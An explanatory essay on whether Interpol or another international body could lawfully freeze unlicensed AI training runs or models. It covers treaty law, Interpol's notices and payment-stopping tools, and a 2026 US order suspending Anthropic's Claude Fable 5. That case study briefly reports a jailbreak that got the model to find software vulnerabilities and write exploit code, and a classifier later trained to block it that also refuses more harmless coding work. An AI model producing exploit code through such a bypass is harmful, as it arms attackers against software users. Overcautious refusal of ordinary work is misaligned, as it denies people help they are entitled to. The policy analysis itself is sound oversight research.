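# Whether an international body such as Interpol could freeze unlicensed AI systems

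## What freezing an AI system means and who could order it

Freezing an AI system means enforcing a binding order to stop its training or, if it is already running, to take it out of use. A freeze can be temporary or permanent. Governments use comparable powers at home when they ground an aircraft type or pull a medicine from pharmacies. No global body has such power over AI. In 2026, a group of national leaders and the UN Secretary-General began calling for an institution that would at least monitor the most capable models. Interpol, which many people would think of first, passes requests between national police forces and has no officers of its own to send into a data centre.

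What a freeze has to stop depends on how companies make models. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Regulators cannot tell beforehand what a model will be able to do, so licensing proposals tend to use the size of the training run as a stand-in. They would require a licence (advance permission from a public authority) for any run that uses more than a fixed number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. This limit is called the FLOP threshold.

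### A company in state X

Suppose a treaty obliges its parties to forbid any training run above 10^25 FLOP without a licence, and a company in state X, a party to the treaty, starts one anyway. This example and its figures are invented. The company has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and plans to run them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The full run would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, three and a half times the threshold, but it would pass the threshold only on the 29th day. An inspector who arrived on day 20 would find a run still under the limit and would have to show what the company was planning, for example from its schedules or electricity contract.

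Between the breach and a silent data centre lie four steps.

1. Detection. Somebody notices the run. The company's own engineers know before anyone else does. The firm that sold the chips, the power supplier and foreign intelligence services may each see a part of it. Treaty inspectors see it only if the treaty provides for inspectors and X lets them in.
2. Finding. Somebody with the authority to do so decides that the facts amount to a breach. X's licensing agency or its courts can decide that the company broke X's law. A treaty body can decide that X itself broke the treaty, for instance by looking away; that decision is a finding of non-compliance.
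3. Order. Somebody with legal power over the company tells it to stop. X's government has that power. A treaty body has it only where X has agreed that the body's decisions bind companies directly, which would make it a supranational body. Otherwise it can address X and nobody else.
4. Execution. Somebody halts the job, cuts the power or seals the building. Usually the company does this itself, because it fears the penalty for disobeying. If it refuses, the people at the door are X's police.

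Outsiders can complete much of this list without X's help. A whistleblower and a few satellite pictures might be enough for detection, and a treaty body could reach a finding at its headquarters abroad. Execution is different because the chips are in a building in X.

A freeze also gets harder to carry out over time. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals during a run so that a power cut does not destroy months of work. A company that obeys an order to stop could use these copies to resume the run at another site the next day. To make a freeze last, the authorities therefore have to secure the saved weights and keep the chips idle. After the run, a company that sells access to the model over the internet can still cut off every customer at once, because the model runs on computers it controls. If it has sent a copy to a branch in another country, X's police can reach only the copy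 in X. If it has published the weights for anyone to download (a model with open weights), nobody can freeze the model by sending an order to a single party.

X's attitude matters at least as much as the technology. X may be embarrassed by the company and glad to act, or it may have secretly encouraged the run. In a variant of the case, it may never have joined the treaty.

### Why the order has to pass through state X

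Treaties bind states because states agree to them. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, wrote in 1927 that the rules of law binding upon states "emanate from their own free will". A company has made no such agreement, so a treaty normally applies to it through the law of its home state. That state passes a statute making the licence compulsory, and the company then answers to the state's regulator. If the state joins the treaty but never passes the statute, the state is in breach, and the company has broken no law there. If the state never joined, neither it nor the company has broken the treaty.

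The 1927 judgment is also the classic authority on why outsiders cannot enter a country and enforce an order there themselves. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish coal ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court there sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that Turkey had no right to try him, and the two governments agreed to put the question to the Court.

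France argued that Turkey had to identify a rule of international law that allowed the trial. The Court disagreed, holding that a state has wide freedom, inside its own territory, to apply its laws to people for what they did abroad. But a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Lawyers call the power to act physically on people and property enforcement jurisdiction, and under the Lotus rule a state needs permission to exercise it outside its own territory.

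The American judge, Moore, recorded in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* that the Court split six to six and that the President's casting vote decided the case. The dispute was over a trial in Turkey, and neither government claimed that it could send police onto the other's soil. The tie therefore casts more doubt on the broad freedom to punish conduct abroad than on the ban on policing another state's territory.

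Suppose a neighbouring state Y, also a party to the treaty, learns of the training run in X. Y's police may not cross the border to stop it, however clear the breach. At home, Y can make unlicensed training a crime under its own law wherever it happens and arrest the company's managers when they land in Y, as Turkey arrested Demons in port. It can also seize the company's money in Y's banks and forbid Y's chipmakers to supply the company.

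Y's claim to apply its law gets stronger if the model does damage in Y. The Court gave weight to the collision's effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. A run still in progress in X has had no effect in Y yet, so Y's claim is weakest at the stage when anyone trying to stop a dangerous system early would need to act.

It is less clear whether "in any form" covers a command sent over a network, which the judges had no reason to consider in 1927. If officials in Y broke into the data centre's systems and halted the run from their desks, they would stop the chips in X without crossing a border.

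An international body needs a state's prior consent to act lawfully on its territory. When joining a treaty, a state can agree to let foreign inspectors enter its data centres and, in principle, even to let an international official shut down a run. UN members have already given a general consent to the binding decisions of the Security Council. An international freeze is therefore possible under the Lotus rule, but only to the extent that states agree to it.

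### What states and companies had signed by November 2026

As of late November 2026, no AI treaty in force gives an international body the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

The most formal text is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in 2024, and early signatories included Britain, the United States, the EU and Israel. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*, a signatory that has ratified the convention must, once it is in force, assess and reduce the harm that AI systems may do to rights and democracy, offer remedies to the people harmed, and report on its measures. The convention contains a procedure for disputes between governments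 over its meaning, but no specific sanctions for a government that fails to comply. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird found "no strict enforcement criteria" in it.

The convention would do very little about the company in X. It covers public authorities and firms that act for them, and lets each state decide how far private companies must follow it. A party also need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, so X could exempt the run by making it a defence project. X could ban the run, but it doesn't need a treaty to do that. A state can also leave the convention by notifying the Council's secretary general.

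A more ambitious proposal came on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had 22 signatories from twenty states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

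Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The wording of the appeal is more modest than the comparison. Enabling verification might mean sending inspectors or creating a shared method for checking what companies declare, and convening states means only calling a meeting. If the company in X crossed the line, such an institution could help detect the breach, perhaps contribute to a finding, and then convene governments, but nothing in the appeal would let it order a freeze. The appeal's capability thresholds are also poorly suited to stopping a training run in its opening weeks, because they depend on what a model can do and testers need a model to test. With a FLOP threshold, someone can at least calculate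 in advance whether a run will cross it.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. It adds that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at the launch. Those are four of the five permanent members of the Security Council. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged member states the same day to explore such an institution.

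The UN has two newer bodies for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to the report of an earlier UN advisory group. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report on AI's risks and opportunities. In September the panel added a brief on the loss of human control. Its reports can influence what governments regard as dangerous, which has some value for a future treaty, but the panel does not inspect data centres.

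On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that vets foreign investment on security grounds, criticised this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The former official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies undertake to meet regularly about standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not legally compel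 any signatory to change what it does, let alone to stop a run.

A later declaration comes closer to describing how a freeze would work. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting hosted by President Macron of France on 9 November 2026. Six states signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The companies promise to build in ways to shut their models down, which would make an order to stop easier to carry out. However, each company still controls its own shutdown, and the signatories agreed no shared risk limits to determine when one is needed. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) likewise found neither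 a timetable nor a sanctions regime in the French presidency's communiqué.

The declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating models. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also joined the meeting, but Britain is not among the six.

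A treaty without the United States and China would miss much of the world's most advanced AI. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quoted the statements from both capitals, which nearly match apart from the name of the technology. In both, the stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Such alerts would be a useful form of detection because they would come from the government best placed to know about an incident, but they would depend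 on that government choosing to send them.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, they pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted no major breakthrough. Bessent described the most concrete outcome the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington had just tightened its export curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the main threats to the détente. The United States needed no other state's agreement to do this, because the curbs apply to sellers at home and the Lotus rule leaves any state free to impose them.

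## What Interpol can and cannot stop

The United States and China belong to Interpol, along with Russia, Iran and 192 other countries, so it already includes the countries that an AI treaty would most need. But Interpol cannot arrest anyone, search a building or seize property, as the law firm Gherson notes in *Critical developments in INTERPOL’s Silver Notice* (2026). Whether a request sent through Interpol could stop a training run depends on the law of the country that receives it.

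### How a request travels

Each member country has a National Central Bureau, an office staffed by its own national police. A detective who needs help abroad goes to this bureau, which contacts its counterparts over Interpol's secure network. The General Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, runs the network and the databases and checks requests against the rules.

Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), the organisation's guide to how it applies its constitution, distinguishes three forms of request. The Secretariat publishes notices, which go to every member. A bureau sends a diffusion directly to the countries it chooses, with a copy in a police database. A message also goes directly to its recipients but normally leaves no copy in the database.

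Under Article 2 of its constitution, Interpol promotes assistance between police forces within the limits of each country's laws, and it must respect the principles of the UN's 1948 human rights declaration. A request therefore needs a legal basis in the sending country, which for an arrest means a valid warrant, and the receiving country's law determines what its police may do in response. The article also confines Interpol to "ordinary law crimes", such as murder, fraud and drug trafficking.

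Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". Some offences, such as treason, espionage and desertion, fall under this ban by their nature. Many others combine an ordinary crime with one of these elements, and the Secretariat then decides which predominates. In one case, Interpol published a notice for a protester who had set fire to a person during a political argument at a demonstration, because the injury outweighed the political element. The Secretariat also considers who the suspect is, which country is asking, what other bureaus think, what international law requires and whether the case would damage Interpol's neutrality. It does not weigh evidence or decide who is guilty.

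The best-known notice is the Red Notice, through which a country asks others to find and arrest somebody for extradition. According to *Red Notices*, Interpol cannot compel the police of any country to make the arrest, and each country decides what legal value the notice has. Many members accept it as a valid request for provisional arrest, so they can hold the suspect while the extradition papers follow (Interpol, 2025). A suspect could therefore be arrested in one country but not in another.

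Notices of other colours deal with missing people, unidentified bodies, threats and criminal methods. Interpol has no notice for shutting down a machine or a business. If police wanted to use Interpol against a training run, they would have to start from its tools for dealing with money.

### Stopping a payment abroad

Interpol's closest tool to a freeze is Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP), which police use to stop stolen money before the thief can move it on. Interpol officials tested an early version during the anti-fraud operation HAECHI-II, according to Interpol's *Financial crime initiatives*. Finextra's *Sibos* gives 2022 as its launch year.

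Security on Screen's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* describes a firm that received an email on 15 July 2024, apparently from a supplier, asking it to send a pending payment to a new bank account in Timor-Leste. The sender's address was a slight misspelling of the supplier's. The firm transferred $42.3 million on 19 July and learned four days later that the real supplier had not been paid. It reported the fraud to the police in Singapore, who used Interpol's I-GRIP system to ask the authorities in Timor-Leste for help, and more than $40 million was recovered.

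Interpol sped up the response by putting the Singapore police in direct contact with the right people in Timor-Leste, but only somebody with legal power over the bank there could hold the money. The same division is explicit in Gibraltar, where the director of the financial intelligence unit told Payment Expert (2025) that the unit combines I-GRIP with "our suspension order powers", which come from Gibraltar's own law. Without such a power, a local official who receives an urgent request can do little more than pass it on.

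Dark Reading's *Interpol Leverages Global System to Curtail Fraud Payments* (2026) reports that authorities in Singapore and Oman used Interpol's system to halt a $6.6 million payment in 2026, during an operation that blocked more than 31,000 bank accounts linked to fraud. Cryptocurrency is harder to stop, according to the same article, because it often does not pass through a bank.

An unlicensed training run could present the same difficulty. If the company rents its chips from a cloud provider, the provider is in the same position as the bank. It is a separate business that can cut off the customer and has its own reasons to obey the local police. If the company owns its data centre, as large developers may, there is no intermediary, so the police would have to send their stop request to the suspect or go to the building themselves.

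Police would also have to establish more before halting a training run than before stopping a stolen payment. Stealing a payment is a crime practically everywhere, and a bank can see the transfer in its records. An officer asked to halt a training run would first have to find out whether training without a licence is illegal in his country, and then whether this run had crossed the threshold.

### Tracing hidden assets

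The Silver Notice helps police find property that criminals have hidden abroad. Interpol began piloting it in January 2025, and its members made it permanent on 30 November 2026, the opening day of their General Assembly in Hong Kong, according to Leung's Associated Press article *Interpol adds Silver Notice to track criminal assets across borders*.

Interpol's *Legal Framework Governing the 2025 Silver Notice/Silver Diffusion Pilot* restricted the new notice to "non-coercive measures". A country could use it to locate, identify or monitor assets, or to obtain information about them, on these conditions:

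- The request concerns a natural person under criminal investigation.
- The crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
- A court or similar authority has already made a decision restraining or confiscating that person's assets.

Once police locate an asset, their country informs the country that asked and explains which legal procedure to follow. The requesting country must then act at once and send its documents, which the Secretariat helps to pass along. Interpol's launch statement said that any seizure would follow from a request between the two countries, subject to national laws.

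The first Silver Notice came from Italy, whose financial police were looking for the assets of a senior mafia figure. It led to more than $1.7 million in cash, real estate, vehicles and cattle in Brazil. In Interpol's *IMPACT|Silver Notice*, Nicholas Court, one of its financial-crime officials, says Interpol then "hands over to the member countries involved", whose police and courts work out the freezing and confiscation between them.

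Reports of the pilot's results differ because Interpol released figures at several points. By November 2025 it had published 133 Silver Notices and 35 diffusions, according to Gherson. Members at that month's assembly used the resolution *Silver Notice and Silver Diffusion Pilot* (2025) to ask for complete results in a year's time. An interim account in 2026 reported over 200 active requests and more than $40 million in assets "traced or identified". The final totals, which the Hong Kong government published in *Crime asset alert goes permanent* (2026), were more than 300 notices and diffusions, about 4,000 responses and over $55 million in assets.

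An editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026) combined the 133 notices from 2025 with the $40 million from 2026 and said the notices had helped to recover the money. Interpol claimed only that assets had been identified, and police can identify a villa without taking it from its owner. Even the final $55 million is only about 2 per cent of the $2.5 billion that the requests covered.

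The most useful feature of the Silver Notice for AI may be that its pilot rules let police look for the instrument and object of a crime as well as its proceeds. If unlicensed training were a serious crime, police might be able to ask other countries to look for the chips a suspect had used. They would still need an individual suspect, because the rules do not allow a notice against a company alone. Finding the model weights would be harder. Gherson reads the framework as covering digital assets such as cryptocurrency wallets, but weights, unlike cryptocurrency, can be copied, so police who found one copy could not assume it was the only one.

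### What the assembly decided about AI

On 3 December 2026, the last day of the Hong Kong assembly, Interpol's members adopted a resolution on AI in crime and terrorism by 106 votes to one. The Hong Kong government's *INTERPOL assembly closes in HK* (2026) lists it among the meeting's key resolutions, along with a common framework for catching fugitives.

The resolution calls on countries to build their police units' technical skills through international cooperation and to share information better, according to a news report in The Standard (2026). It also encourages them to work with technology firms and AI developers. Where appropriate, police should issue Purple Notices, which describe criminals' methods, equipment and hiding places. The Chinese-language World Journal's *國際刑警大會在港閉幕 通過AI打擊犯罪決議* adds that these skills include digital forensics and detecting AI-generated material.

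This programme targets criminals who use AI, for example to write scam messages or terrorist propaganda. Neither report describes any measure to restrict who may train a model or to license developers. Neal Jetton, Interpol's director of cybercrime, told Politico that AI had allowed existing crimes to spread, but that even the newest hacking models did not create new kinds of crime, according to the Romanian site CursDeGuvernare.

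The same article notes that the mandate of Jetton's unit excludes government-backed activity. The unit helps national police make arrests and develop their own abilities. A state that trained a dangerous model itself would therefore fall outside the mandate of the Interpol department that knows most about computers.

### The company in state X, with and without a law

The invented company starts a training run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP without a licence. In the first case, X has made unlicensed training a crime, as the treaty requires, with a maximum sentence of five years. When X's police learn of the run, they can get a warrant and seal the data centre without Interpol's help.

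Interpol becomes useful once the case crosses a border. Suppose the chief executive flies to state Z, keeps money in state Y, and has sent a saved copy of the half-trained model to the company's branch in Y. A court in X issues an arrest warrant, and X's Interpol bureau requests a Red Notice. Whether Z arrests her depends on Z's law. Once a court has restrained her assets, X can request a Silver Notice to trace her money. X's bureau can also send Y's bureau an urgent message about the copy of the model the same afternoon. If unlicensed training is also a crime in Y, the police there can ask a judge for a warrant and stop the branch from resuming the run. Otherwise, they may have no lawful reason to enter the building.

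Interpol would also have to accept unlicensed training as an ordinary crime. The parts of its guide on sanctions and export controls describe fairly similar cases, though none involves AI. In these cases, people exported dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, without the licence their country required. An unlicensed export, like an unlicensed training run, may not have harmed anybody by the time the police intervene.

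Interpol has often accepted such requests. In one case, the exported goods were controlled under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did not matter that the importing country had never joined the treaty. In another, the goods were on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, and the suspect seemed to have acted for profit with no link to a government. X's request would be much like these. A widely accepted AI treaty would strengthen that request, because Interpol gives weight to rules that reflect an international consensus.

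If X has signed the treaty but never passed the law, its police have no crime to investigate. Y could still obtain a warrant for the managers under its own law and request a Red Notice. Interpol might agree if Y is enforcing a treaty that most of the world has accepted, but it is less likely to do so if the rule is Y's own. It has refused several requests based on one country's sanctions where other countries did not share that country's position. Even a published notice would only make travel riskier for the managers and would not stop the run in X.

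Interpol is least useful if X itself is the developer. The guide describes a suspect who tried to export dual-use goods in breach of an international organisation's controls. Interpol refused the request because officials of the exporting country had said publicly that he was acting to benefit the importing state, so taking up the case would have compromised Interpol's neutrality. It refused another request after finding emails between the suspect and somebody at the importing country's atomic energy agency. If X's army were running the data centre, the ban on military matters would be a further obstacle.

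Y's government would want to put pressure on X by announcing that X was behind the run, but under these decisions it could lose Interpol's help by doing so. In a case that Interpol did accept, officials had warned in general terms about adversaries obtaining sensitive technology but had not accused the importing state outright. Y's ministers might therefore have to keep quiet about X's role, the most important fact in the case, so that their police could go on using Interpol's network.

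X could also object through its own bureau. Serbia protested when Bosnia sought a Red Notice for the former separatist leader Milorad Dodik on a charge of attacking the constitutional order. Serbia's interior ministry then announced that Interpol had found the request contrary to Article 3 (Red Notice Law Journal, 2026). The Secretariat has to take an objection into account, but an objection does not decide a case by itself.

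If the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on X's AI programme, police could then use Interpol to pursue the people who supplied it with chips, but not to enter the data centre. Interpol generally accepts requests that enforce the Council's sanctions, and it has done so where the buyer was a company that the Council had listed as a branch of a country's defence organisation.

### How governments misuse notices

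The main objection to giving Interpol stronger powers is that governments already abuse the ones it has. An alert can lead to refused visas, blocked travel, trouble with banks and exclusion from a profession before any court reviews it (Zivla, 2026). Leung reports that rights advocates accuse China of using Red Notices to silence its critics. Ben Keith, a lawyer who challenges such notices, fears that autocratic governments will use the Silver Notice to hunt dissidents and journalists. Gherson has similar worries about Russia, Venezuela and Pakistan, which all took part in its pilot. The Silver Notice does not require a conviction, so a government need only open a criminal investigation and get one of its own judges to restrain the target's assets.

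An Interpol task force of lawyers, police officers and other specialists reviews every Red Notice before publication. Diffusions about wanted people are less well controlled. Interpol's *Compliance and review* explains that they reach other bureaus by email before the review is finished, with a warning that the Secretariat has not authorised them. A government can therefore use a diffusion to send a name to foreign police straight away.

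Anyone who believes that Interpol holds improper data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, a quasi-judicial review body that can have the data corrected or deleted. The Commission has four months to decide on a request for access and nine months to decide on a request for deletion, but it often misses these deadlines. In *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, Bromund, Magri and Grossman attribute part of the delay to the Secretariat, which in 2024 took up to six months to answer some of the Commission's questions.

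Reforms adopted in November 2025 give the Secretariat 45 days to say whether it holds data on the person. Bromund and his co-authors welcome this deadline but criticise another new rule, which makes the Commission wait for the Secretariat to finish any review of its own. That review has no firm time limit, so someone jailed while awaiting extradition could lose the chance of an emergency ruling. The reforms also bar the Commission from reading direct messages between bureaus unless it learns of a possible violation or a recipient gives permission. Police exchange more than 28 million such messages a year, and Bromund and his co-authors expect abusive governments to exploit the restriction.

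If Interpol could order freezes, a government that wanted to help its own AI industry could accuse a foreign competitor of training without a licence. If the order came on the first day of a 100-day training run and Interpol took nine months to review it, the company would win its case nearly six months after its model should have been finished. It could resume training from its saved copies, but a competitor might have released a better model by then. Governments could also seek freezes against developers whose models answered questions they wanted to suppress.

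A later editorial in the same Hong Kong newspaper, The Standard's *After the Wan Chai assembly* (2026), argues that a national court should review each case before anybody freezes assets. That would give a wrongly accused company some protection if the court was independent, but it would also return the decision to the state where the chips are. An international freeze that did not depend on that state would need its own tribunal, able to hear a company within days. Interpol's Commission, which decides what may stay in police files, was not designed for this work. A new tribunal could examine each request closely because there are far fewer very large training runs than fugitives.

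### What would have to change

The first requirement is a shared criminal offence. A treaty could oblige every party to criminalise unlicensed training above the threshold, with a maximum sentence of at least four years to meet the standard of the Silver Notice pilot. Police in different countries would then have a legal basis for helping each other, and Interpol could cite an international rule when somebody called a request political. Interpol would not need to change its constitution.

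Police would also need a fast way to send requests, modelled on I-GRIP, with a contact in each country who is available at all hours and knows where the data centres are. National law would have to let that person suspend a run for a few days while a judge considered the evidence, much as Gibraltar's authorities can suspend a payment. Interpol could build the channel, but its record on speed is mixed. I-GRIP went from a trial to a working system in about a year. The Silver Notice, which carries no power to stop anything, was first proposed in 2015 and took eleven years to be permanently adopted.

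With both changes in place, a cooperative state could act on a foreign tip within hours, though it could still refuse. To give Interpol the authority to order a freeze, members would have to rewrite Article 2, which makes all of Interpol's work subject to national law, and change their own laws so that their police had to obey. Freezing a government's own model would also require an exception to Article 3.

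Interpol's members have relaxed Article 3 before without rewriting it. In 1984 they allowed cooperation against terrorism, and in 1994 they extended it to genocide and war crimes. These decisions widened the range of crimes that police could ask each other about. They gave the Secretariat no authority over any police force, so they are weak precedents for giving it the power to issue orders.

Interpol's members also have a practical reason to refuse it the power to freeze AI systems. Its secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, told the Hong Kong assembly that "our neutrality allows cooperation to continue" when governments are at odds. If the Secretariat could shut down a Chinese or American data centre, China and the United States would have grounds to restrict their dealings with Interpol, and police everywhere could find it harder to pursue murderers and fraudsters. No known published draft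 of an AI treaty gives Interpol this role.

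## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5

The closest thing so far to a freeze of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) happened in June 2026. The US Department of Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and within hours Anthropic switched off two new models for all customers worldwide.

On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding software weaknesses before attackers did. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the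 researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, addressed to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. "Until further notice", the company had to apply for a licence before exporting either model or giving foreigners access to it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military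 intelligence* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off by midnight.

Lutnick's order formally imposed a licence requirement, not a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic shut everyone out of the models because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online. Short accounts tend to make the order sound broader than it was. For example, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that the administration barred foreign nationals from using the models and so forced Anthropic to disable them.

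Anthropic also described the order slightly too broadly, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it covered "any foreign national". The export regulations use the term "foreign person", which excludes lawful US residents, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A German engineer with permanent residence in the United States could therefore have kept working with the models.

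Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A rule in the Export Administration Regulations lets it demand a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but never to control access to an AI model.

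It is doubtful that the department had this power, because Anthropic's foreign customers never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the weights stay on computers that serve the model in the company's name. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

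The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, since instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology, but doubts that this would justify cutting off all foreign access.

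Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. A week later the department withdrew it.

### How the suspension ended

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

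After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, leaves no part of the restriction in force, although a July report by S&P Global (2026) described it as "partially reversed". The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

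To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. He did not explain which of these changes had persuaded him.

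Anthropic also tested other models on the task in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer publishes the weights of its models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked the Commerce Department whether it had judged open-weight models by the same standard and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

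In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other part of government had needed to approve the letter, because the usual review by the State, Defense and Energy departments applies only to licence applications. When asked who had assessed the model, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre agree that both the old and the new safeguards are extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell what technical finding the order was based on.

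The order was enforced very quickly. A business partner detected the problem, one department made the finding and issued the order, and Anthropic carried it out the same evening. Anthropic was subject to American courts and could cut off every user itself. An international body would have neither advantage without help from the state where the developer is based.

The order also affected customers in countries whose governments had no part in the decision. Under the Lotus rule, the United States did not need their permission. US allies lost a tool they had been using for cyberdefence, and the European Commission, which has its own power over models sold in the EU, warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

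### What can be switched off, and by whom

Fable 5 was about as easy to stop as a model can be. The table runs from the easiest case to the hardest.

| What has to stop | Who holds the switch | Can it start again? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that customers use over the internet | The developer, and any cloud provider that offers the model | Yes, within hours or days |
| A training run in a known data centre | The developer, the cloud provider or the power supplier | Yes, from the last saved copy |
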